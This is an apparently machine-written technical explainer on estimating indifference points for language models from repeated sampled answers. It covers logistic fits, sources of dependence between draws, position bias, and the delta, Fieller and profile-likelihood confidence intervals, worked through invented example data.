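# Confidence intervals and sample sizes for language model indifference points

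## How an indifference point is estimated from repeated answers

An indifference point is the amount of a good at which a decision-maker is equally ready to choose either of two options. Economists and psychologists have long measured these points in people, and researchers have more recently measured them in large language models to learn how a model weighs one value against another, such as money against a user's comfort or a sure payment against a gamble. The method needs no access to the model's internals. A researcher writes a dilemma that includes a number, asks it many times with different values of that number, and looks for the value at which the answers split evenly.

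### A graded dilemma

Suppose a model has promised to keep a secret, but a stranger will lose x dollars unless the model reveals it. The model will probably keep the secret if the loss is $10 and reveal it if the loss is $100,000. This is a graded dilemma, in which one quantity varies while the rest of the text stays the same.

Each tested value of x is a stakes level. The levels in order form the ladder, and the space between two neighbouring levels is a gap. A draw is one answer sampled from the model at one stakes level with one prompt. The choice curve gives the probability that the model breaks the confidence at each value of x. The indifference point, or threshold, is the value of x where that curve crosses one half.

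A threshold of $1,000 would mean that the model treats keeping this confidence as worth $1,000 of a stranger's money. This is an exchange rate, the amount of one good that the model treats as equal to a unit of another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computed such rates for the lives of different populations and the well-being of particular individuals, but used utility functions rather than a ladder of stakes.

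An exchange rate needs a varied quantity with a unit. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a dilemma similar to the confidence dilemma, in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes had four levels of severity, which for assault ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that causes fractures. In all six models, the share of answers in favour of reporting rose with severity and fell with the witness's closeness to the culprit. Those shares form a kind of choice curve, but the severity levels have no unit, so a crossing point between "moderate" and "major" can't be stated as an amount, as it could be with dollars.

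### Early experiments

The design has a precedent in animal research, where biologists test, for example, how much cold an animal will put up with for better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to text in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They told nine models that they were playing a game for points, in which picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points but picking 3 also brought momentary pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. (A parallel version offered pleasure for picking 2.) They drew 50 answers at each intensity, fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers, and solved for the intensity at which the probability of picking 3 fell to one half. With no pain or pleasure attached, all nine models picked 3 every time. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 at low intensities and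 mostly avoided it beyond some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain first at every intensity, so they had no threshold within the tested range.

Keeling and colleagues wanted to know what such behaviour could contribute to debates about sentience, and they warned against treating it as a test. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) adapted the design, replacing pain with consequences such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power. They sampled 50 answers at each of eleven intensities, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Only 15 of their 48 combinations of model and consequence had a switching point within the range of intensities tested.

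In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured indifference points in money. Their models acted as assistants and decided whether a user should accept a partial refund in return for an inconvenience, for example an hour's wait. The refunds ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps on a logarithmic scale, and the price of the wait was the refund that a model accepted with probability one half. This price was €0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used the same basic procedure on current models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a sure payment, which they set at eleven levels between 5 and 15 tokens, with 50 draws at each level.

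### Why the answers vary, and the curve they follow

A language model writes by sampling tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that temperatures below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, temperatures above one spread it out, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and the share of each answer over many repetitions estimates that answer's probability.

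For a model that answers with a single token, the sampling rule already has the shape of a standard statistical curve. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that it is mathematically the same as the logit model that economists have fitted to human choices since the 1970s. Write B for "break the confidence" and K for "keep it". Among answers that are one or the other,

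P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of B − logit of K) / temperature)).

Now suppose that the difference between the two logits rises in a straight line with x, where x is the stakes in log10 dollars, so that $10 is 1, $100 is 2 and $1,000 is 3. The formula then becomes the logistic choice curve:

P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (x − threshold))).

When x equals the threshold, the exponent is zero, so P is one half. The slope measures how sharply choices change around that point. Under these assumptions, halving the temperature doubles the slope and does not change the threshold.

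The straight line is an assumption that a language model's architecture does not guarantee. The derivation is also weaker for a model that reasons before it answers, because the model's probability of answering B is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might have sampled. That average need not be logistic, so for these models the curve is a convenient description.

Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long faced the same situation, and much of the statistics of indifference points comes from their work. One of their standard experiments runs a block of trials at each of several fixed intensities, which is the same design as a ladder with repeated draws at each rung. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, call this the method of constant stimuli. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, chose the logistic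 curve for convenience, without a theoretical reason, and noted that data seldom settle which of the usual S-shaped curves fits best.

### The graded set and its fit

The running example uses invented data. A researcher puts the confidence dilemma to a model at five stakes levels and samples ten answers at each. The model breaks the confidence 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 times, respectively. These answers are the graded set.

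| Stakes level | x (log10 dollars) | Graded set: "break" out of 10 | Fitted probability | Step set: "break" out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| $100 | 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 4 | 9 | 0.92 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.99 | 10 |

The fitted probabilities come from maximum likelihood, the usual method for choosing a curve. Each candidate pair of values for threshold and slope gives a probability for each of the 50 answers: P for a "break" and 1 − P for a "keep", with P calculated at that answer's stakes. The product of these 50 probabilities is the candidate's likelihood, the probability that it would have produced exactly the observed answers. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood. No formula gives it directly, so the software has to search for it, as Palamedes Toolbox's *How a Maximum-Likelihood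 fit may fail* explains for psychophysical data.

For the graded set, the search ends at a threshold of 3, which is $1,000, and a slope of about 2.4 per tenfold increase in stakes. The threshold is $1,000 because the data are symmetric around that value. The slope means that each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of breaking the confidence by exp(2.4), or about 11. Moving the threshold up by half a unit, to about $3,160, while keeping the same slope makes the observed answers about 20 times less probable. A smaller shift reduces their probability much less, so a wide range of thresholds remains compatible with the data, and a confidence interval describes that range.

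Maximum likelihood has a known weakness: it reacts violently to an answer that the curve treats as nearly impossible. Wichmann and Hill give an example from a visual detection task. An observer has answered all of the first 49 trials at the brightest level correctly, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. That one answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The blink is a lapse, an answer unrelated to the stimulus. With a language model, a lapse might be a formatting error or a slip that has nothing to do with the stakes. The usual remedy is a curve with a floor and a ceiling,

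P = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x),

where F is the logistic curve, γ is the lowest probability that the curve can reach and λ is the distance by which it stays below 1. When Wichmann and Hill let λ take any value up to 0.06, the blink barely mattered and the slope came out at 1.062. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) still treats this form as standard. The graded set has no lapses, and the plain two-parameter curve is enough for it.

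### Why the stakes go on a log scale

The five stakes levels span a factor of 10,000. On an ordinary dollar axis, the lowest four would fall in the bottom tenth, and the fit would depend heavily on what happens at $10,000. A logistic curve fitted to the graded set in plain dollars puts the threshold at about $3,900. It predicts a 17% chance that the model breaks the confidence over $10, though the model never did so in ten draws, and a 23% chance at $1,000, where it did so in half the draws. The curve fits poorly because it assumes that an extra $1,000 matters as much on top of $50,000 as on top of $10. A log scale instead assumes that equal ratios matter equally, which is more plausible. It also rules out negative thresholds, which would be meaningless here.

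Whether to use a log scale depends on the range. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues fitted their token gambles on a linear scale, which is reasonable for a ladder that only runs from 5 to 15.

Cedro and colleagues found that some models tended to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 but accept nearby amounts. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek-V3 in the scenario about waiting for an appointment and for Llama in the one about waiting for food. Every level in the graded set is a power of ten, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but in a real experiment it would be safer to use amounts such as $13 or $870.

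### The step set

The last column of the table shows the other running example, the step set. It uses the same ladder and number of draws, but this model never breaks the confidence at $1,000 or below and always breaks it at $10,000 or above. The choice curve seems to jump within the single gap between those amounts, which makes it a step curve. Statisticians call such data separated, and no finite slope fits them best.

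Data like these are common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers showed perfect separation on a version of the pain game that described intensities in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", so Keeling and colleagues had to leave the model off their regression plot. Cedro and colleagues also report sharp boundaries between refusal and acceptance for most of their models and scenarios.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

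A curve can fit the answers well and still give an imprecise estimate of the indifference point. Wichmann and Hill point out in *The psychometric function II* that even with a good fit, experimenters need to know how variable the curve's parameters are before they can tell whether two conditions differ. The same applies when comparing two models, or one model before and after training.

The standard error of the fitted threshold is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the whole experiment, with the same prompt, ladder and number of draws. The counts would differ a little each time, perhaps coming out as 0, 2, 4, 9 and 10, and so would the threshold. Researchers usually have only one data set and must estimate the standard error from that. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues report a measure of this kind, the standard deviation of the measured indifference point when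 they put the same prompt to a model repeatedly. It was 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the prompt stays fixed, a standard error of this sort doesn't include variation in the threshold from changes in wording.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method designed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The percentage of experiments in which it does so is called its coverage. A researcher can check coverage by simulating a model with a true threshold of $1,000, generating 10,000 data sets of 50 answers each, computing an interval from each one, and counting how many intervals contain $1,000. If 9,500 do, the coverage is 95%. If only 8,800 do, the coverage is 88%, and the intervals overstate the precision of the estimates. Coverage is a property of the method, so it doesn't tell a researcher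 whether the single interval from a real experiment contains the true threshold.

Because the fit uses log10 dollars, an interval that is symmetric on that scale is asymmetric in dollars. For the graded set, 50 answers give an interval that reaches roughly 0.4 either side of the estimate of 3, from 2.6 to 3.4. Adding 0.4 to a base-10 logarithm multiplies the amount by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and subtracting 0.4 divides it by the same number. The interval therefore runs from about $400 to about $2,500. That is $600 below the $1,000 estimate and $1,500 above it, so no single "plus or minus" figure in dollars describes the interval. A threshold of $2,000, twice the estimate, is well within it.

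## What the interval is meant to cover

The interval of about $400 to $2,500 for the graded set describes one exact prompt. But someone who reads that a model values keeping a secret at $1,000 will probably interpret the figure more broadly, and may assume that it would hold if the dilemma were reworded or that it describes how the model treats secrets in general. The same answers can estimate one of these quantities precisely and leave the others almost unknown.

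### Three possible targets

The most specific target is the set of choice probabilities for one exact prompt and the threshold they imply. This threshold is uncertain only because the number of draws is finite, so a researcher can narrow the interval by taking as many draws as the budget allows.

A broader target is the average indifference point over prompts with the same meaning. "A stranger will lose $1,000" and "someone you have never met will be $1,000 poorer" describe the same stakes, but a model may have a different indifference point for each. The researcher tests only a few of the very many possible wordings.

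The broadest target is a disposition, such as a tendency to put confidentiality above money, that should also hold in other scenarios. Rewording the dilemma about the stranger can't establish this, because every version uses the same scenario. The researcher would also have to test dilemmas about, say, a patient's diagnosis and a colleague's plan to resign.

Suppose a researcher writes the confidence dilemma in five ways and collects 1,000 draws for each, spread evenly over the usual ladder. The thresholds are about $320, $630, $1,000, $1,260 and $4,000, and each curve is about as steep as the graded set's. For the wording with the $1,000 threshold, the 95% interval runs from about $810 to $1,230. For the average over all wordings with the same meaning, the five thresholds are in effect the only data, and the standard 95% interval for their mean (taken on the log scale) runs from about $310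 to $3,200. With 10,000 draws per wording, the first interval would shrink to about $940 to $1,070, but the second would barely change, and the researcher would need more wordings to narrow it much.

Benchmark scores raise the same issue. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the population of similar questions. Intervals for the population are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that published intervals reflect, at best, repeated sampling at identical settings. In Messing's simulations, the coverage of such intervals falls as the data grow, because the intervals shrink while the error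 from an arbitrary choice of prompt does not. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) treats this as an estimand error, in which the researcher estimates one quantity and reports it as another.

Evidence for a general disposition is harder to get. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to thousands of forced choices per model. Utility almost always rose with the number of members of the same group saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). But the paper is about a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour, so even very consistent answers to one kind of question may not predict what a model does elsewhere.

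### What makes draws independent

The interval for the graded set assumes that its 50 answers are independent, so that for a given prompt and stakes level, knowing one answer would not help predict the next. Suppose a software fault had recorded every answer twice. The counts would be 0, 2, 10, 18 and 20 out of 20, and the estimate would still be $1,000. But the interval would shrink from ±0.40 to ±0.28 on the log scale, even though the researcher had learned nothing new.

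Draws can be dependent for several ordinary reasons. Within one conversation, a model may stick to its earlier answers, which is why Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck started a new conversation for each draw. Some software also stores the answer to a prompt and returns it whenever the same prompt comes in again, so ten answers from such a cache count as one draw. Prompt caching is mostly harmless, because the server reuses its intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt but the model still samples a new answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies the small numerical differences that this reuse causes. A fixed random seed can also make draws dependent, since, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the randomness of sampling. Ten calls with the same seed may return the same answer ten times.

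Whether draws count as independent also depends on the target. A thousand draws from one wording are independent evidence about that wording, but not about wordings in general, because they share whatever is peculiar to that one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem for reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

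### Why temperature zero doesn't help

At temperature zero, a model that answers in one token gives the same answer every time at a given stakes level. One call per level therefore shows which side of the threshold that level is on, and repeating the call adds almost no information.

Identical requests to a model don't always give identical results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to the size of the batches in which servers process requests, which varies with how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different logit. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the lab's work, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts, all of which agreed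 for the first 102 tokens.

Even a one-token answer can vary in this way. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that rounding can flip a choice when the two highest scores are nearly equal, as they are at an indifference point. If a model at temperature zero broke the confidence in seven calls out of ten, the split would reflect the load on the server that day rather than estimate a 70% choice probability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, so models that reason first can vary more.

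Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change what is being measured. In one example, a model's probabilities of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, averaging 2/3. At temperature zero, probabilities above 1/2 become 1 and those below become 0, which raises the average to 3/4. Researchers who want to describe a model as people use it should sample at the temperature those people use. *Utility Engineering* took ten draws per prompt at temperature 1 for most of its experiments. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted average utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, so temperature made little difference there.

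### Token probabilities in place of draws

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its logits. If the model answers in a single token, one pass through the network directly gives the probability of "break" at a given stakes level. Ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate of that probability. When the true probability is one half, about a third of all sets of ten contain at most three or at least seven "break" answers.

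Using token probabilities removes the sampling variance but leaves a little rounding noise. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running the same prompts 50 times on each of several models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Only about 1% of all the probabilities they tracked had a range of at least five percentage points, but most of the tracked probabilities were close to zero.

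The threshold may still differ between wordings and scenarios, and the logistic curve may fit the probabilities badly. An interval of almost zero width is correct for one prompt at one temperature, but it would be far too narrow for the average over wordings.

The method fails when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written "so I should keep the secret", the probability that the next token is "keep" is close to 1, even if half of its possible lines of reasoning would have led to the other answer. To estimate the overall share of "keep" answers, the researcher has to sample many complete lines of reasoning, so the estimate again has sampling variance. The researcher also has to sample repeatedly when a provider hides the probabilities.

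Even when the probabilities are available, the first token can predict the written answer poorly. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the two sometimes disagreed. In those cases, the written answer was more robust to reordering the options.

### Buchanan and Foster's two estimators

Buchanan and Foster used both kinds of data in one study. They asked twelve models to choose, without reasoning first, between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. They used the choices to estimate risk aversion, which works as an exchange rate between return and risk.

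The risk-aversion estimates for the seven open-weight models come from regressing the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" on the differences in return and risk between the portfolios. Those for the five proprietary models come from a logistic curve fitted to sampled answers by maximum likelihood. In both cases, the estimate is the negative of the ratio of two coefficients. Each open-weight model needed one pass for each of 680 pairs of portfolios in each order. Each proprietary model was given 400 pairs in both orders, with 20 draws for each pair in each order, or 16,000 draws in total.

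All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates from 0.003 to 0.011 and standard errors that all rounded to 0.000. The scale of the choices, which acts as the slope, was less certain for some models. It was 0.381 for GPT-4o (standard error 0.046) and 1.044 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (standard error 0.192).

For the proprietary models, these standard errors reflect the finite number of draws. For the open-weight models, the logits are fixed for a given prompt, so the standard errors reflect how far the logits depart from the assumed utility formula. Neither kind accounts for changes in the prompt's wording. Ministral 3's estimated risk aversion was 0.0114 with a standard error of 0.0003, but under two other wordings the estimate was 0.0043, a difference of more than twenty times that standard error.

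Buchanan and Foster also tested whether irrelevant features of the question changed the strength of preference. When both options were the same portfolio, a model without position bias would have split its answers evenly between A and B. Their index is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always chose the same label. Nine of the twelve models averaged below 0.1, which corresponds to a 95 to 5 split.

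Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, giving an index of 1. The scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, and GPT-4o scored 0.301. By the index's formula, the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama, 15 for Gemma and 6 for GPT-4o.

Such shifts matter for an indifference point even if the model still ranks clearly unequal options the same way. On the graded set's curve, anything that triples the odds of breaking the confidence lowers the threshold by 1.1/2.4, or 0.46 on the log scale. That would lower it from $1,000 to about $350.

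### Why both option orders are necessary

Position bias is strongest near indifference, where indifference experiments need the most accuracy. Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the model's estimated utilities were equal. Asking for reasoning first made the estimated bias larger in all four models tested this way, and also changed its direction in one of them.

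A general correction for a model's favourite letter isn't enough, because a model could choose A and B equally often overall and still change its answer to the confidence dilemma when the options swap places. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates a preference for certain letters, pooled over many questions, from the tendency of a particular answer to change with the order. Using the same order for every model doesn't make a comparison fair either, because, as *GYROval* (2026) points out, the bias shifts each model's results by a different amount. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents both orders equally often and draws the label letters at random.

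Averaging over the two option orders can make a sharp switch look like a gradual curve. *Utility Engineering* asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and different sums of money. It always chose the car over $1,000 and always chose $10,000 over the car. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, so it chose whichever option came first. Each order gives a sharp switch, but the average share choosing the money is 0 at $1,000, one half at $3,000 and 1 at $10,000.

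The graded set could have arisen in the same way. Suppose that five of the ten draws at each level listed "break the confidence" first and the other five listed it second:

| Stakes level | "Break" listed first | "Break" listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| $100 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| $1,000 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| $10,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
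| $100,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

The totals still give a threshold of $1,000 and a slope of 2.4, but that slope describes neither order. The model switches between $100 and $1,000 when "break" comes first, and between $1,000 and $10,000 when it comes second.

*Utility Engineering* interprets always picking "A" as a model's way of expressing indifference in a forced choice, and found that averaging over the orders made its utilities better at predicting other choices. On that reading, $1,000 is still a sensible summary of the table, but the interval is less trustworthy. If the model's answers at $1,000 depend entirely on the order, five draws in each order will always result in each option being chosen exactly five times, whereas the usual formula assumes that this count varies as it would in ten coin tosses.

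A researcher can avoid this by recording the order of every draw and adding a position term to the logistic curve, as Buchanan and Foster did for the proprietary models. The two orders then share a slope but have separate thresholds, and the midpoint between those thresholds on the log scale is the indifference point with the position bias removed.

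## Intervals computed from the fitted curve

The range of about $400 to $2,500 for the graded set comes from the delta method, the simplest of three standard ways to compute an interval for a fitted curve's threshold. The other two are Fieller's method and the profile likelihood. All three give similar intervals on the graded set. On less informative data, their upper limits can differ by a factor of almost thirty, mainly because they treat uncertainty about the slope differently.

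### The threshold as a ratio

The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), and they are zero when P is one half. On this scale the logistic curve becomes a straight line,

log-odds of "break" = intercept + slope × x,

which crosses zero at

threshold = −intercept / slope.

Both coefficients are estimates, so the threshold is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Toxicologists have the same problem with the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of a group of animals, and much of the research on these intervals comes from their field.

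The arithmetic is easiest with u = x − 3, which is 0 at $1,000, 1 at $10,000 and so on. The graded set's intercept is then 0 and its slope is still 2.40. Their standard errors depend on how much information each stakes level provides, and the weight n × P × (1 − P) measures this, where n is the number of draws and P the fitted probability. From $10 up to $100,000, the weights are 0.08, 0.77, 2.50, 0.77 and 0.08. Answers that were almost certain in advance provide little information, so the ten draws at $1,000 have 60% of the total weight. The variances are

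Var(intercept) = 1 / (sum of the weights) = 1 / 4.195 = 0.238

Var(slope) = 1 / (sum of weight × u²) = 1 / 2.185 = 0.458,

and their square roots give standard errors of 0.49 for the intercept and 0.68 for the slope. These short formulas work because the graded set is symmetric around $1,000, which makes the two estimates uncorrelated. In other data sets they usually have a covariance, which any logistic regression program reports.

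### The delta method

The delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimate. Write t for the estimated threshold on the u scale. The approximation gives

Var(t) ≈ [Var(intercept) + 2t × Cov(intercept, slope) + t² × Var(slope)] / slope².

For the graded set, t is 0, so only the first term remains. The standard error is 0.49 / 2.40, or 0.204, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of 3 give 2.60 to 3.40, which is $400 to $2,500. The slope's standard error has dropped out, so the interval would be the same if the slope were known to be exactly 2.40.

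A delta interval is symmetric on the scale used to compute it. Computing it directly on the dollar amount gives a standard error of about $470 and an interval of $80 to $1,920. The log scale is the better choice here for the same reasons as in the fit, but the data alone don't determine that choice.

### Fieller's method

Fieller's method tests every possible threshold. If t is the true threshold, the true log-odds at t are zero, so the estimated log-odds there should be within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of experiments. The confidence set contains every t that passes:

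(intercept + slope × t)² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(intercept) + 2t × Cov(intercept, slope) + t² × Var(slope)].

This is a quadratic inequality in t. For the graded set it becomes

5.74 t² ≤ 3.84 × (0.238 + 0.458 t²),

and collecting the t² terms leaves 3.98 t² ≤ 0.916, so t is between −0.48 and 0.48. In dollars, the interval runs from about $330 to $3,000.

Fieller's method recalculates the bracket on the right for every candidate, while the delta method calculates the same bracket only once, at the estimate. Uncertainty about the slope makes the log-odds more uncertain far from $1,000, so more distant candidates pass the test.

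### The profile likelihood

The third method works with the likelihood directly. It fixes the threshold at some candidate value, finds the slope that fits best given that threshold, and compares the result with the best fit overall. The comparison uses the deviance, which here is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

deviance(t) = 2 × [log-likelihood of the best fit − best log-likelihood with threshold t].

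The interval contains every threshold whose deviance is at most 3.84, or 1.96². The deviance of the true threshold would exceed this value in 5% of large experiments. At either end of the interval, the observed answers are about 6.8 times less probable than under the best fit.

For the graded set this gives about $380 to $2,600. The best slope falls from 2.40 at $1,000 to about 2.05 at either end of the interval. Because the method compares likelihoods, it gives the same limits whether the researcher expresses the threshold in dollars or log dollars, as long as the fitted curve is the same. Fieller's method also has this property.

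### What an uncertain slope does to the limits

The slope matters more when the threshold is near the end of the ladder. A second model might break the confidence 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5 times out of ten on the same ladder. Its fitted threshold would be about $97,000. Its slope would be 2.45, almost the same as for the graded set, but the slope's standard error would be 1.07 instead of 0.68.

| Method | Graded set (0, 1, 5, 9, 10) | Second model (0, 0, 0, 1, 5) |
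|---|---|---|
| Delta | $400 to $2,500 | $31,000 to $300,000 |
| Fieller | $330 to $3,000 | $32,000 to $8.5 million |
| Profile likelihood | $380 to $2,600 | $36,000 to $1.1 million |

The lower limits nearly agree because the ladder has several levels below $97,000, but there are no data above $100,000. A steep curve crosses one half near $100,000, while a shallower curve that also fits the answers tolerably might not reach one half until $1 million. The best-fitting slope at the profile interval's upper limit is only about 1.0. The delta interval leaves out such shallow curves because it extends equally far in both directions on the log scale.

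Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives a rule of thumb for when the delta method is safe: the standard error of the denominator should be less than a third of its value. The graded set passes, with 0.68 / 2.40 = 0.28. The second model fails, with 0.44. Another common check is the quantity

g = 1.96² × Var(slope) / slope²,

which is 0.31 for the graded set and 0.74 for the second model. McKee, Klein and Teller (1985), in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions*, cite the statistician David Finney's observation that well-behaved data usually give a g below 0.4. When the threshold is at the weighted centre of the ladder, as in the graded set, Fieller's interval is exactly 1 / √(1 − g) times as wide as the delta interval. For the graded set that is a factor of 1.20.

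### When Fieller's set has no end

As g approaches 1, Fieller's interval widens without limit. When g is above 1, the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the data can't rule out a flat curve at the 95% level, and the set of accepted thresholds is unbounded.

If a model breaks the confidence 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 times out of ten, the fitted slope is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.21. The fitted threshold is still $1,000, and the delta method gives an interval of about $5 to $200,000. Fieller's method and the profile likelihood both give intervals that include every amount of money. A model that ignores the stakes and answers at random could easily have produced these counts, and it would have no indifference point.

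*Ratios* and *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explain the different cases with a drawing. The horizontal axis shows the denominator and the vertical axis shows the numerator. The estimated pair is a point, and an ellipse around it represents the uncertainty. The slope of the line from the origin to the point is the estimated ratio. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse form a wedge, and their slopes are the confidence limits. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero, the wedge includes that axis and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the ellipse surrounds the origin, every ratio is possible.

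Between these extremes, Fieller's set can have two separate pieces. *Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)* (E, Hannig and Iyer, 2009) reproduces an example with five doses at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a log scale and five animals per dose, of which 2, 2, 4, 3 and 5 died. The set consists of all thresholds below 0.59 or above 62.76. More than half of the animals died overall, so a slowly rising curve would reach a death rate of one half at a very low dose, and a slowly falling curve would reach it at a very high dose. An experimenter who is sure that higher doses don't reduce deaths can discard the second piece, but the first still has no lower limit.

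Franz argues that an infinite interval is the correct result when the denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero, because the ratio may then be arbitrarily large and the experiment has provided little or no information about it. Franz also cites the Gleser-Hwang theorem that any method which always gives finite limits for such a ratio can have coverage far below its stated level. Reporting only the finite intervals doesn't help, because their coverage can be arbitrarily low too. The statistics program described in SAS's *Inverse Confidence Limits* reports unbounded limits as missing, so a researcher could easily leave the affected language models out of a table. When the interval for an indifference point is unbounded, it's better to report that the answers did not show an effect of the stakes.

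Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*, disagree. They reason that the true ratio is finite and the true denominator isn't zero, and that Fieller's method doesn't use this information. Their version adds a penalty that pushes the estimated slope away from zero and adjusts the intercept to match. A large enough penalty guarantees a finite interval, and they recommend the smallest penalty that does.

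Their first premise is reasonable for a drug that is known to work. For a language model, whether the stakes matter is often part of the question, and a method that assumes they do will produce an exchange rate even from random answers. The penalized interval also depends on the unit of money, because changing the unit moves the zero point of the log scale. For the graded set, the interval is about $330 to $2,700 with stakes in dollars and $350 to $2,850 with stakes in thousands of dollars. The other three methods don't depend on the unit when they work on the log scale.

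### The Wald interval for the slope

A researcher may also want an interval for the slope, for example to compare how sharply two models switch. The usual choice is the Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the graded set, this gives 2.40 ± 1.33, or about 1.1 to 3.7.

The Wald interval for a slope is symmetric, although the evidence usually isn't. Slopes of 1.1 and 3.7 are at the two edges of the interval, but the graded set's answers are almost 30 times less probable under 1.1 than under the best fit, and only about three times less probable under 3.7. The profile likelihood, applied to the slope instead of the threshold, gives an interval of about 1.35 to 4.15. Fifty answers are fairly good evidence against a very shallow curve but weak evidence against a steep one, because a steep curve would often produce similar counts.

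Very steep curves cause a worse problem. As the data approach separation, the slope's standard error grows faster than the slope, so the slope's Wald interval can include zero even though the answers depend strongly on the stakes. Fieller's method uses the same standard error, so its confidence set can become unbounded for this reason too.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Statisticians have long disagreed about which of the three threshold intervals to use. *Confidence intervals for the 50 per cent response dose* (Faraggi, Izikson and Reiser, 2003) describes the delta and Fieller methods as the usual choices and likelihood intervals as a more recent recommendation. It compares all three with an adjusted likelihood interval and a form of bootstrap.

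Wang and colleagues first simulated ratios of two normally distributed averages, with 10,000 data sets per condition. They varied the power of the test for a nonzero denominator, which is the probability that an experiment distinguishes the denominator from zero. These are their results for nominal 95% intervals with 20 observations, a true ratio of 1 and uncorrelated numerator and denominator:

| Power | Fieller sets that were unbounded | Fieller coverage | Delta coverage | Penalized Fieller coverage |
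|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 0% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.6% |
| 80% | 20.5% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
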